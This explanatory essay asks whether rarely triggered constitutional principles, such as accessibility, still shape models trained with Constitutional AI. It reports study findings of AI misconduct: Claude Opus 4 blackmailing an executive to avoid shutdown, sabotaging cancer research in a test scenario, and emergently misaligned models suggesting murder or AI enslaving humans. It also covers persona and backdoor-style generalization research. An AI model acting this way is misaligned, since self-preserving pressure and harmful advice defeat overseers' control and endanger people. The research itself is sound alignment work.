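# Whether rarely triggered constitutional principles generalize from sparse training signal

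## How a constitution becomes training signal, and why some principles get little of it

A large language model first learns to predict text from a huge body of writing, and its developers then train it further to behave as an assistant. Developers can guide this later training with a constitution, a written set of principles that they train the model to follow. Some companies call their version a model spec. Certain principles, most clearly honesty, apply to nearly every conversation, while others apply only occasionally, such as making an answer usable for a disabled person, respecting the customs of a minority culture, or taking care over what a child may read.

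Training uses a finite collection of user messages, called the prompt set, and a rarely triggered principle is one that is relevant to hardly any of them. One principle in a constitution may get hundreds of usable training examples while another gets none. Whether a rarely triggered principle still shapes the finished model's behavior is an unsettled question in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend.

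### From a written principle to a label

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure that raises the question. The researchers, who worked at Anthropic, wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label thousands of harmful answers, so they replaced those labels with a model's interpretation of 16 written principles. They started with a model trained only to be helpful, which would assist with a dangerous request as readily as with any other.

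In the first stage, the researchers gave this model a prompt meant to draw out harmful behavior, such as a request for help getting into a neighbor's wifi. After the model answered, they picked a principle at random and used it to ask for a critique of the answer and then a revision that addressed the critique. They did this four times for each prompt, picking a principle at random each time. Then they fine-tuned a pretrained model (trained it further on a smaller, chosen dataset) using the prompts and the revised answers. The dataset did not include the critiques or the wording of the principles.

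In the second stage, the fine-tuned model produces two responses to the same prompt. Another model, the judge, receives the conversation, the two responses marked A and B, and one of 16 principles chosen at random. Under one of these principles, the judge compares which response "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The judge gives each letter a probability, and those probabilities are the label. The researchers use many such labels to train a preference model, which scores a response to a given prompt. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the assistant generates responses, the preference model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

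Bai and colleagues made one such comparison for each of 182,831 prompts. Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of these while red-teaming, or trying to provoke a model into bad behavior, and a language model generated the rest. The preference model also learned from 135,296 comparisons about helpfulness, which people labeled without using the constitution.

The assistant in training never receives the text of the constitution. Only the judge and the model that writes the critiques do. A principle can affect the assistant only by changing a revision or a label, and each label is based on a single principle. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* explains that the model does not consult the whole list every time, but it "sees each principle many times during training". This doesn't guarantee much training signal, because a principle can come up a thousand times on prompts where it makes no difference to the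 revision or label.

This hardly mattered with the 2022 list. Many of its 16 principles restated harmlessness in slightly different words, and the prompts were attempts to elicit harmful responses, so the prompts were relevant to the principles.

### A public constitution on prompts that nobody chose for it

The fit no longer held in 2023, when Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked members of the public to write a constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that they recruited 1,002 US adults, a sample meant to match the country by age, gender, income and geography, and screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own.

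Moderation removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and irrelevant entries, leaving 275 statements. The voters fell into two opinion groups, so the researchers estimated the probability that a member of each group would agree with a statement, then ranked statements by the product of the two probabilities. A statement therefore ranked low if either group strongly disagreed with it. The researchers worked down the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number they counted in Anthropic's own constitution. After they merged and reworded some statements, the public list had 75 principles, nearly all of the form "Choose the response that...". Anthropic's list, which the paper calls the Standard constitution, has 58.

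The team trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the pretraining data, the human feedback on helpfulness, the number of training steps, the random seed and the harmlessness prompts. Any difference between the models must therefore come from the constitutions. But using the same harmlessness prompts also meant that the judge applied the public's principles to prompts that nobody had chosen with those principles in mind.

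Anthropic's post about the project, *Collective Constitutional AI*, acknowledges that this was "likely a mistake", because some of the public principles may not be relevant to the prompts. The team noticed too late to start again. The post adds that future experiments of this kind must find a way to build prompt sets that are relevant to every principle in the constitution. The following year's paper says more mildly that tailoring the prompts to the public constitution might have been better. Neither account names the principles that had too few relevant prompts or says how many they had.

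Principle 14 in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* is the obvious candidate for a principle that gets little training signal. It favors the answer that is "most understanding of, adaptable, accessible, and flexible to people with disabilities". The researchers made it by merging three statements from participants, and the Standard constitution has no close match.

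Care for children and respect for minority cultures are harder to find. None of the 75 public principles mentions children or culture. Principle 55 comes closest, calling for acceptance of people of different races, ages, religions, sexual orientations and economic backgrounds. The organizers seeded the vote with example statements about non-Western perspectives and the needs of marginalized communities, but neither reached the final list. Anthropic's own list covers both topics. Its principle 28 prefers the response that would be least objectionable "if shared with children", and principles 13 to 16 concern offense to people from non-Western or poorer societies. The problem of rare principles therefore also arises in constitutions that developers write.

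*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the work that produced the 2022 crowdworker prompts. The 2023 models followed the 2022 methods, so their harmlessness prompts were probably similar. Reviewers tagged about 3% of those red-team conversations by topic. Discrimination and hate speech were the most common tags, and child abuse was among the less common. Of the 115 prompt writers who answered a demographic survey, 106 reported no disability. Someone trying to get a slur out of a chatbot may well bring up disabled people, but has little reason to ask for a recipe in a layout that a screen reader can handle. That request belongs with the helpfulness prompts, where people supplied the labels and the constitution did not apply.

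Nobody measured whether the public model learned the disability principle. It scored lower than the Standard model on a test of social bias, but Huang and colleagues say that their evaluations do not directly assess adherence to particular principles. *C3AI* (2025), a paper on writing and evaluating constitutions, reviewed earlier work and found that nobody had yet investigated how closely a constitutionally trained model follows a specific principle.

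### Counting the comparisons that teach something

Some arithmetic shows how little a principle can get. Let N be the number of comparisons in training and K the number of principles. Let r be the share of prompts to which a given principle is relevant, and d the share of response pairs, on those prompts, that differ in the respect the principle concerns. If each comparison uses one principle at random, the expected number of informative comparisons for that principle is

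N × (1/K) × r × d

The last factor is needed because a label carries information about accessibility only if one response is more accessible than the other. If, for illustration, N = 100,000, K = 60 and d = 0.5, each principle comes up in about 1,667 comparisons, whatever its subject. How many of those comparisons produce an informative label then depends on r.

| Share of prompts to which the principle is relevant (r) | Comparisons under the principle | Of these, on relevant prompts | Informative comparisons |
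|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,667 | 833 | 417 |
| 0.01 | 1,667 | 17 | 8 |
| 0.001 | 1,667 | 1.7 | 0.8 |

A principle about courtesy might belong in the top row, as might the public constitution's principle favoring the "least scary" response, which can distinguish between two answers to a great many violent prompts. A principle about disability could easily belong in the bottom row for a set of red-team prompts, where the expected count is below one. If the draws are independent, the chance that a training run contains no informative comparison for such a principle is e^(−0.83), or about 43%.

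The real figures from 2022 support the same conclusion. If 182,831 comparisons are spread evenly over 16 principles, each principle comes up about 11,400 times, and one with r = 0.001 and d = 0.5 would get between five and six informative comparisons. It would get about one if the comparisons were spread over the 75 public principles.

Some evidence from real use suggests that r = 0.001 is not too pessimistic. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) used a model to identify the values Claude expressed in 308,210 real conversations that called for judgment. They found 3,307 distinct values. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4% of the conversations, while three quarters of the values, such as "filial piety", each appeared less than 0.04% of the time. At r = 0.0004, the table's last column would read 0.3. This is only an analogy, because the study counted values that a finished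 model expressed to its users, and a principle can be relevant to a prompt without the model expressing it. Claude's users also don't resemble a crowd of red-teamers.

The figure for d is, if anything, too high. Both responses come from the same model, so if that model never offers a text description alongside a chart, neither response will contain one, and d will be close to zero where training on the principle is most needed. The critique stage can help because a revision can introduce behavior that the model did not produce unasked. It also draws principles again, which gives each one more chances to be applied to a relevant prompt. With 100,000 prompts, 60 principles and four rounds of critique, each principle guides about 6,700 revisions. At r = 0.001, six or seven of those would fall on relevant prompts, which is better than one but still few.

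How the principles are written also affects how often each idea is sampled. The Standard constitution has four near-identical principles about non-Western audiences, so together they come up four times as often as a single one would. For the public constitution, the researchers merged similar statements so that no idea would gain weight merely because several people had submitted it. Three statements about disability became one principle, which is drawn about a third as often as three separate ones would be. The training signal also depends on how much weight each label gets. Early versions of both models overemphasized harmlessness so much that they apologized in reply to "hey". Anthropic fixed this by giving the harmlessness data less weight when training the preference model, which reduced the influence of every principle, including the rare ones.

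One objection to the formula is that it counts only comparisons judged under the principle itself. At r = 0.001, a set of 100,000 prompts still contains about 100 that touch on disability, and the judge labels about 98 of them under other principles. If one of those principles asks for the most respectful or the clearest response, the judge may often pick the more accessible one. The objection is sound as far as it goes, but it relies on other principles to supply the missing signal, and an experiment is needed to test whether they do.

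More data of the same kind is a poor remedy. Training would need 12 million comparisons to reach 100 informative ones at r = 0.001, with the other figures unchanged. Two hundred prompts about disability would yield as many, provided the judge labeled each one under the disability principle.

### Labels on prompts where the principle is irrelevant

In the bottom row of the table, the principle is irrelevant to the prompt in about 1,665 of its 1,667 comparisons. None of these studies measured what happens in those comparisons, so what follows is inference. Suppose the prompt asks how to pick a lock and the random principle is the one about disability. Neither response mentions disability, but the format still requires a choice between A and B. That choice most likely depends on some feature close to the principle's wording, such as a kinder tone, plainer sentences, or general considerateness.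 The preference model receives the label without the principle, so it can learn that the warmer answer about locks deserves a higher score. Over 1,665 such comparisons, the disability principle may well push the assistant toward politeness or clarity while teaching it next to nothing about accessibility.

Using probabilities as labels reduces the problem. A judge with no basis for choosing can give each letter a probability near 50%, and that label only pulls the two scores together. Bai and colleagues found the judge's probabilities reasonably well calibrated on test questions about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, but they did not test whether the probabilities stay near 50% when the principle is irrelevant. When they let the judge reason in writing before answering, it put nearly all the probability on one letter, so they had to clamp its probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

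Their paper shows one case, from the critique stage, of a principle being applied outside its topic. The prompt asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. By the third revision, the answer states that theft is illegal and unethical and suggests food banks. In the fourth critique, evidently written under the principle about young children, the model objects that frank talk of illegality "may be too intense" for them, and its fourth revision drops the legal point. Nothing in the prompt suggests that a child is involved. Fine-tuning on revisions like this one would teach a model to be vaguer about the law when asked about shoplifting, and it is hard to see how that would help children.

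### Transfer within a principle and transfer to a principle

Transfer is a change in behavior on prompts unlike those in training. For rare principles, the term covers two questions, and answering one does not necessarily answer the other.

Transfer within a principle means generalizing from a few examples to new situations that the same principle covers. Suppose training included three correctly labeled comparisons in which the better response took account of a user's blindness. It is uncertain whether the model would then also respond better to a user with dyslexia, or to one who mentions no disability and simply asks for the same information without a table. Red-team prompts add to this concern because the few that touch on disability are likely to be about insults. A model could learn from them not to mock disabled people without learning anything about serving them.

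In transfer, a model improves on a principle without training on any examples of it. The improvement has to come from training on something else, perhaps from principle 15 of the public constitution, on respect and dignity, or from a general disposition that many principles foster together. A fair test compares the result with the pretraining default, which is how the model would behave from its general text training alone. Pretraining text covers wheelchairs, captions and screen readers extensively, so a model may have learned to treat a deaf user well entirely from that text.

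At r = 0.001, on the figures above, chance alone could give one training run an informative comparison or two and another run none, even with the same constitution and prompts. An experimenter can remove this element of chance by fixing the number of examples and testing on new situations, or by removing every prompt for one principle and then testing that principle. No published study seems to have done the second for a single positive principle such as accessibility. The public-constitution project did neither, and without a count of its disability prompts, we can't tell whether its model would test generalization from a few examples or from none.

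## The view that a few examples shape the whole character

A training run can easily contain no informative comparisons for a principle about disability. On one view of fine-tuning, the finished model may still follow the principle, because training examples matter mainly as evidence of what kind of assistant is speaking. On this view, thousands of comparisons that favor patient, honest and considerate answers make the model behave as an assistant with those traits would. Such an assistant would take care to help a blind user even if blindness never came up in training.

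On the strongest version of this view, a model could learn a rare principle without any examples of it, because it would learn from the examples for all the other principles. Even comparisons that looked wasted because they don't involve the rare principle would help. For instance, a label that favors the kinder of two answers about picking locks has nothing to do with accessibility, but it is further evidence that the assistant is kind.

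### Persona selection

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) sets out persona selection, the hypothesis behind this view. To predict text well, a model in pretraining has to represent the people in it, such as a politician giving a speech or a man deciding whether to recommend a former colleague for a job he wants himself. The model therefore learns to simulate many characters. Later training draws out and refines one of them, which Marks and colleagues call the Assistant, and the Assistant's traits explain much of the behavior users see.

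This view comes with a rule for predicting the effect of a training example. Given a prompt x and a response y, one asks what sort of character would say y in response to x. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character, even in unrelated situations. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) similarly recommends imagining the sort of person who would excel at the training task and asking how that person would behave elsewhere.

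Bayes' rule shows why a little data could go a long way. For two characters, A and B,

odds of A over B after training = odds before training × (probability of the examples under A ÷ their probability under B)

Suppose that pretraining favors a competent character over a malicious one by 1,000 to 1, and that the malicious character is twice as likely to produce each training example. Ten examples multiply the odds of the malicious character by 2^10, or 1,024, which makes the two characters about equally likely. Ten more put the malicious character ahead by about 1,000 to 1. The examples only have to select the character, because pretraining has already supplied its other habits.

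These figures are invented, and fine-tuning is not literally Bayesian updating. Marks and colleagues think a strict version of the comparison is somewhat too strong for the evidence, and they are unsure how much of an assistant's behavior its persona explains. The formula is still useful for seeing what the view requires. Examples that are equally probable under two characters can't help to choose between them, however many there are.

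### Emergent misalignment

The best-established case of narrow training with broad effects is a harmful one. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding requests that never mentioned security, each paired with code that contained an undisclosed vulnerability. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code also lets every account on the machine alter the copy. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on requests outside the training set.

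The fine-tuned model also changed in ways that had nothing to do with code. The researchers asked it eight open-ended questions and used another model to rate the harm in its answers. When a user said they had had enough of their husband, it suggested a hitman. When asked for philosophical thoughts about AI, it answered that AI should enslave humans. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The figure was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for broad bad behavior that follows fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behavior.

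The fine-tuned models typically still refused openly harmful requests, so they had not simply lost their safeguards. The team also fine-tuned some models to comply with such requests, and those models did so without becoming broadly misaligned.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same spread after training models on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and personal finance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice listed robbing a bank first. Reinforcement learning also produced the effect, using a grader that rewarded incorrect answers with a score and gave the model no wording to imitate. This result is relevant to constitutions because the second stage of Constitutional AI also trains the assistant on scores.

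A few examples can also give a model a broad character that isn't malicious. Betley, Cocola and colleagues, in *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which the assistant gives an obsolete 19th-century name for a bird species. Afterwards, the model said there were 38 US states and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. Another model, trained to name only Israeli dishes when asked for a dish, then took Israel's side on political questions.

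Two hundred examples are few for fine-tuning, but a rare principle is likely to get far fewer, perhaps one or two. So these experiments don't show that so few examples can shape a character. They do lend some support to the stronger version of the view, in which a constitution's whole dataset indicates the character, and this helps the model learn the rare principle.

### The motive behind the code

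In one of several controls, Betley and colleagues trained models on secure code written for very similar requests. These models did not become misaligned, so coding practice did not cause the misalignment. The most informative control kept the same insecure code but changed the users' messages to request vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class about security. Models trained on this version showed no broad misalignment on the standard questions.

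The responses in both datasets were identical, so the datasets should have had the same effect if the habit of writing insecure code were what spreads. They differed only in the apparent reason for the responses. Someone who slips a vulnerability into a stranger's program without saying so is probably malicious or at least reckless, while someone who writes one for a security teacher is doing as asked. Betley and colleagues therefore hypothesize that the assistant's perceived intent causes the effect. Marks and colleagues compare it to raising a child, who learns to be a bully when praised for bullying but learns to act when praised for playing a bully in the school play.

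On this account, a model trained on a constitution's labels generalizes from the motive that best explains the preferred responses, and harmlessness data is ambiguous about motive. A refusal to explain how to get into a neighbor's wifi might come from someone who cares about the neighbor, or from someone who worries about being sued. If the model learns the worried character, there is no reason to expect it to take any care over a screen reader. In the formula, plain refusals are about equally probable under both characters, so thousands of them may do little to favor the caring one. An answer that declines and then helps the user get their own connection would be better evidence of care.

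*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) qualifies the result of the legitimate-purpose control. The researchers trained models on the same data, then wrapped each test question in text that resembled the training prompts, with a mention of class materials and a note about legitimate purposes. With the wrapper, GPT-4.1 models gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with almost never without it. GPT-4o models did so only 0.3% of the time with the wrapper. So in GPT-4.1, the stated purpose had confined the bad character to prompts that looked like the training data rather than removing it altogether.

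The same researchers also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, which is closer to the case of a rare principle, whose examples are always a small part of a larger dataset. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, and less than 0.4% of the time otherwise. By analogy, a few accessibility examples in a large dataset might only improve answers to similar-looking prompts. That inference is probably too pessimistic, because the helpful conversations suggested a very different character from the insecure code, whereas most of a constitution's data should suggest the same character as its accessibility examples.

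### Persona features inside the model

If fine-tuning selects a character, that character should leave a trace in the model's internal activity. Wang and colleagues looked for one with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into a large number of features, many of which people can interpret. They compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice and picked out the features that had become more active. They then strengthened or weakened each of these features to test which ones controlled behavior.

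The most powerful feature, which the researchers named the toxic persona feature, responds in ordinary text to quotations from morally dubious characters. The passages that activate it most include one in which a German wartime pilot laughs about firing on a crowd. Strengthening the feature in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed such answers. The researchers suggest that a character of this kind is more likely to give bad advice, so training on bad advice reduces error by strengthening the feature, which also brings out the character's other behavior.

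Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found comparable features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. Fine-tuning on human-written documents with relevant content did not reliably produce misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a model had generated from the same content produced it. Evidently, the form of the examples matters as well as the kind of character they show.

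Wang and colleagues report that a few hundred benign samples are generally enough to realign a misaligned model. They took the GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. About 120 examples brought misalignment almost to zero. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced misalignment to 0.5%, even though health advice has nothing to do with code. This looks very encouraging for rare principles, since good examples in one field repaired behavior in others.

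There are two reasons for caution. First, GPT-4o was a well-behaved assistant before the experiment, so the benign samples restored a character that earlier training had established, but a new habit required by a constitution has no earlier version to restore. Second, the model that recovered through training on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one that recovered through secure code. Its general character had improved a great deal, but its coding habit had improved less because the health examples did not address it.

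### Why the general lesson may be easier to learn

A model trained on insecure code could in principle learn only to write insecure code, with no change to its other behavior. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, tried to produce a similarly narrow change by training a model on bad medical advice. Adding good advice on other subjects to the training data did not work. They succeeded only by directly penalizing any change in the model's behavior outside medicine.

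They then compared the general solution with the narrow one on three measures:

- **Efficiency.** For a given size of change to the model's parameters, the general solution fits the training data better.
- **Stability.** Small random disturbances to the general solution do less damage to that fit.
- **Significance.** For a given size of change, the general solution has a larger effect on the model's predictions about pretraining text, which suggests that it draws on a distinction the model already uses a lot.

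If kindness works the same way, a model should learn to be considerate in general more easily than it learns to be considerate about locks, and a disabled user would get some of the benefit. However, Soligo and colleagues made these measurements on harmful advice. They acknowledge that the measures lack a strong theoretical basis and that they did not test whether the measures can predict how a model will generalize.

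The bird-name experiment suggests where the advantage might come from. The training examples are equally consistent with a character who lives in the 19th century and one who does so only when naming birds. But pretraining text contains many speakers from the 19th century and, as Betley, Cocola and colleagues point out, none of the second kind. The general character is therefore much more likely before fine-tuning begins.

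This argument can also count against transfer. Many decent people in books and on the internet would refuse to help with a burglary but never think about screen readers. A model trained on red-team prompts could take on such a character without fitting the training data any worse, and pretraining would not push it toward one who also thinks about screen readers.

### Explanations still in competition

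Researchers still disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar et al., 2026), a benchmark paper, lists three families of explanation: a latent misaligned persona that fine-tuning strengthens, the intent or context that the data implies, and properties of the training process itself. Each is based on experiments with different models, data and training setups, so nobody can yet compare them directly. They may also be partly compatible, since implied intent could select a persona. For a rare principle, researchers would check something different under each explanation: whether the selected character would follow the principle, whether the training data reveals a caring motive, and whether general kindness is in fact easier to learn.

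*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents the sharpest challenge to the persona account. The researchers measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the training data in the original model's internal representations, then fine-tuned the model. Answers were less harmful the farther the prompt was from the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset (−1 would be a perfect inverse ordering). Rewriting the same content as code instead of advice, or the reverse, cut misalignment by an average of 52.5%. They argue that a model that had switched to an evil character should be evil more or less everywhere. When they instructed models to act evil, the average correlation with distance was close to zero.

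That last comparison is weaker than it looks, because the average for the evil instruction covers values from +0.69 in one model to −0.66 in another, and fine-tuning gave about −0.66 in that second model too. The effect of distance after fine-tuning is much more consistent, and it is the finding that matters for rare principles. A request for a recipe that a screen reader can handle has little in common with a request for help breaking into a neighbor's wifi. If good behavior fades with distance as bad behavior does, training on red-team prompts would do little to improve the response to the recipe request. This is an extrapolation, since Li and colleagues did not test good behavior or reinforcement learning.

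*Persona-Model Collapse* offers a different complication.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep its characters distinct. To the extent that emergent misalignment is this kind of damage, it is a poor guide to how training on good examples will affect a model. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) adds that persona selection doesn't predict how coherent the resulting character will be. An incoherent character might be kind in general but lack particular habits of kindness.

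Benchmark results also support this view, though the effect varies widely between models. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and separately scored eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception and discrimination, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result). The average shift was largest for Ministral-3-14B, at 0.565, and smallest for Qwen3.8-27B, at 0.001, though the fine-tuning method may have reached too little of Qwen's unusual architecture. Gemma-4-31B, the other most recent model, shifted by only 0.079.

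They also compared pairs of fine-tuned models that had identical misalignment rates on the eight standard questions, and in 68% of these pairs the models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviors. An overall rating of a model's character is therefore a fair guide to how badly it behaves on average but a much weaker guide to any single behavior, and a rare principle concerns a single behavior.

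### Common villains and uncommon habits

Pretraining text is full of villains, from novels and films to news reports and forum arguments, and they tend to share a recognizable set of opinions and ambitions. Characters who remember that a screen reader can't interpret a picture of a table are much less common. If fine-tuning works by selecting among characters learned in pretraining, emergent misalignment may depend largely on how common villains are, and the same kind of generalization may not occur for the habits that rarely triggered principles require.

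Marks and colleagues accept a version of this point. Where the ideal assistant differs from a normal, nice character in a book, they recommend explicitly adding characters with the missing traits to the training data. Their examples are traits that hardly any character has, such as comfort with being switched off. Attention to disabled readers is a less extreme case, since many real people have it, but much of the writing that shows it is probably specialist.

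A defender of the view can reply that the screen-reader habit need not define a character by itself. It may belong to a wider caring character, as belief in 38 states belongs to a 19th-century one. The bird names did not pick out any particular Victorian, and Betley, Cocola and colleagues say that their "persona" may be only a loose set of behaviors from the same period. Caring behaviors could form a similar set. There is also some evidence that a model could readily adopt a caring character. Marks and colleagues cite work that places the Assistant close to helpful, professional human characters in a model's internal representations, and such professionals include teachers and nurses, whose work involves adapting to the people in front of them. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that good behavior can also spread from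 narrow safety training, an effect called emergent alignment.

No experiment has yet tested this reply on a habit as specific as accessibility. The reply works only if the selected character already has the habit at a high rate, because selecting a character can raise a habit only to that character's own rate. Suppose that competent writers in the pretraining text describe a chart in words without being asked 5% of the time, and that caring writers do so 8% of the time. A complete switch to the caring character would then raise the rate only from 5% to 8%, and the model would still leave most blind readers without a description.

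The reply is therefore more convincing for some principles than for others. Care for children is central to what people mean by good character, and stories show it constantly, so it has a good chance of transferring. For disability, transfer probably depends on what the user says. If someone mentions being blind and asks for help with a chart, almost any considerate character will describe it. If the user doesn't mention a disability, the right response depends on a professional habit that many considerate people lack. Respect for minority cultures may be the hardest case, because a warm character from the majority culture might be willing to follow a custom but offend without noticing because the custom didn't come to mind.

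## The view that principles without their own prompts stay untrained

If a model can have a kind character and still lack the habits that a rare principle requires, training has to instill those habits in some other way. A second view is that fine-tuning instills them only on prompts that resemble the training prompts, and that the model otherwise falls back on its pretraining default. A principle with no prompts of its own would then have no effect.

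The view gets its force from the way training works. Each training prompt makes small changes to the model's parameters, and those changes also alter the model's answers to other prompts, some much more than others. In simplified form,

change in behavior on prompt x = sum over training prompts i of k(x, i) × g(i)

Here g(i) is the push that training gives on prompt i, and k(x, i) is the share of that push that carries over to prompt x. If k is close to zero between every training prompt and a blind user's request for help with a chart, training on burglary questions will not change the answer about the chart, however long it goes on. Persona selection predicts that k stays large across unrelated topics because the same assistant is speaking in all of them. The second view predicts that k falls off quickly, as the harm did in Li and colleagues' experiments on distance from the training data.

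*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which concerns another easily neglected value, adds that defaults might survive even long training because alignment training may not select against behavior the model treats as consistent with its pretraining. For example, training won't penalize an answer for leaving out a text description if no prompt makes the omission matter.

### What the default looks like

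Existing web pages are a poor source for learning accessibility. WebAIM (2025), an accessibility organization, ran an automated check on the home pages of a million leading websites and found that 94.8% failed to meet the standard accessibility guidelines. Text had too little contrast on 79.1% of the pages, and 55.5% had images with no text alternative for screen readers. The average number of errors per page rose from 51 to 56.1 in the 2026 check, according to WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility*.

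Models that learned from such pages build more of them. In *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites*, Huq, Haider and colleagues (2026) had current coding agents build 90 websites from prompts that did not ask for accessibility. None of the sites was fully accessible, and all 90 had contrast failures, although 80 passed every functional test. The researchers could read summaries of the agents' reasoning for 81 runs. Accessibility came up in 39 of those, but no agent checked for it in any run.

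The agents had some knowledge of accessibility that they didn't use unless asked. When Huq and colleagues reran 24 of the builds with a file of accessibility instructions, the average accessibility score rose from 88.1 to 92.1 out of 100. (Even then, no site was fully accessible, and the score for working features fell by 19 points.) The second view predicts roughly this kind of unused knowledge for a principle that training neglected.

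These agents were finished products, though, so the results reflect all of their training, not just the pretraining default. The agents also don't simply copy the web. Only 21 of the 90 sites failed the guideline on text alternatives, well below the share of home pages with undescribed images, though the two studies used different tools on very different sites. The choice of model also made a significant difference to the score. Something in how developers build their models probably changes the default, though outsiders can't tell what.

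*Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (2025) makes the corresponding claim about minority cultures, that models favor Western contexts because they learn mostly from English and Western text. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) put ten questions from international values surveys to 12 models, including several from China. Two models refused too many questions to be scored. The other ten all landed in the self-expression half of a map of cultural values, which fits earlier findings of a Western lean. But changing the tone of the prompt could move a model about as far as the distance between two countries. Nguyen and Ahmad conclude that a model's apparent culture depends at least as much on the survey method as on the training data. The Western lean therefore seems real, but its cause is less certain than the argument from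 defaults requires.

Later training could correct the lean if enough of its prompts touched on culture. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami et al., 2026) used a model to tag cultural content in public training datasets. It found such content in 65% of a multilingual pretraining sample, 12% of the prompts in an instruction dataset, 18% of those in a dataset of AI preference labels, and 0.8% of those in a reasoning dataset. These figures are rough, because human annotators often disagreed about what counted as cultural, but the 12% for instruction prompts is still over a hundred times the 0.1% that seemed plausible for disability among red-team prompts. However, the tag covers anything from a holiday to a translation into Brazilian Portuguese, and few such prompts would test whether a model respects a minority's customs.

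### The Claude 4 diagnosis

The best-documented gap in alignment training concerns Claude 4, a family of models that Anthropic released in 2025. These models behaved well in chat. Anthropic also tested them as agents, which could act through tools such as email. In one fictional scenario, the agent reads company emails showing that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in up to 96% of runs.

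Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations:

- Training meant to make the model helpful, honest and harmless was accidentally rewarding this behavior.
- The behavior had spread from some other part of training, such as training for capabilities.
- Safety training had gaps, so the model never learned how to act in such scenarios and reverted to what it had picked up in pretraining.

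They now think the third is largely responsible. Nearly all of the safety data for Claude 4 was ordinary chats without tools, which had been enough while people mainly used the models for chat.

Several results support this view. Better safety data reduced the bad behavior, and so did changing the model's expectations about AI before fine-tuning, without changing the fine-tuning data. Further reinforcement learning also reduced it, which would be odd if reinforcement learning were the cause. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, adds that the team ran a scaled-down version of the original alignment training on a smaller model. The rate of misalignment fell only slightly and leveled off early. So the old data was not teaching the model to blackmail, but adding more of it would not have trained the model to stop.

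The second explanation is harder to dismiss on this evidence, because the reinforcement learning runs used only environments aimed at harmlessness and didn't test what effect training on coding or other skills might have.

### The same scenario under another name

In a further test, Kutasov and colleagues put Claude Sonnet 4 in a scenario where the agent could sabotage cancer research. They varied only the AI's name, calling it either Claude or one of several names picked at random. The model misbehaved much more often under the other names, but still did so fairly often as Claude.

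The researchers think the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it the way such stories usually go, with an AI that behaves badly when it is about to be switched off. On this reading, the name Claude partly recalls the character that safety training shaped. Someone who believes in persona selection could also cite this result, since it suggests that training did attach good behavior to a character and that the character partly disappears with its name. The rate of bad behavior under the name Claude is harder for that view to explain. If many well-behaved chats had settled what sort of assistant Claude is, adding an inbox and a dilemma should not have made so much difference.

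Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested more directly whether the effects of pretraining can persist through later training. They pretrained small models that differed only in their pretraining text about AI, then fine-tuned them all on the same data, including about 150,000 safety examples. The test questions were about what an AI would do when it could gain from deception or from seizing power. A model pretrained on ordinary web text chose the bad option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for a model whose pretraining text also included many accounts of AI systems behaving well.

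The safety examples dealt mostly with dangerous requests and toxic language, not with deception or power-seeking by the AI itself. Differences from pretraining therefore persisted on matters that fine-tuning did not cover. However, a third model, pretrained on extra accounts of AI systems behaving badly, chose the bad option less often after the same fine-tuning than the model pretrained only on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier for later training to remove.

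### Ten thousand correct refusals

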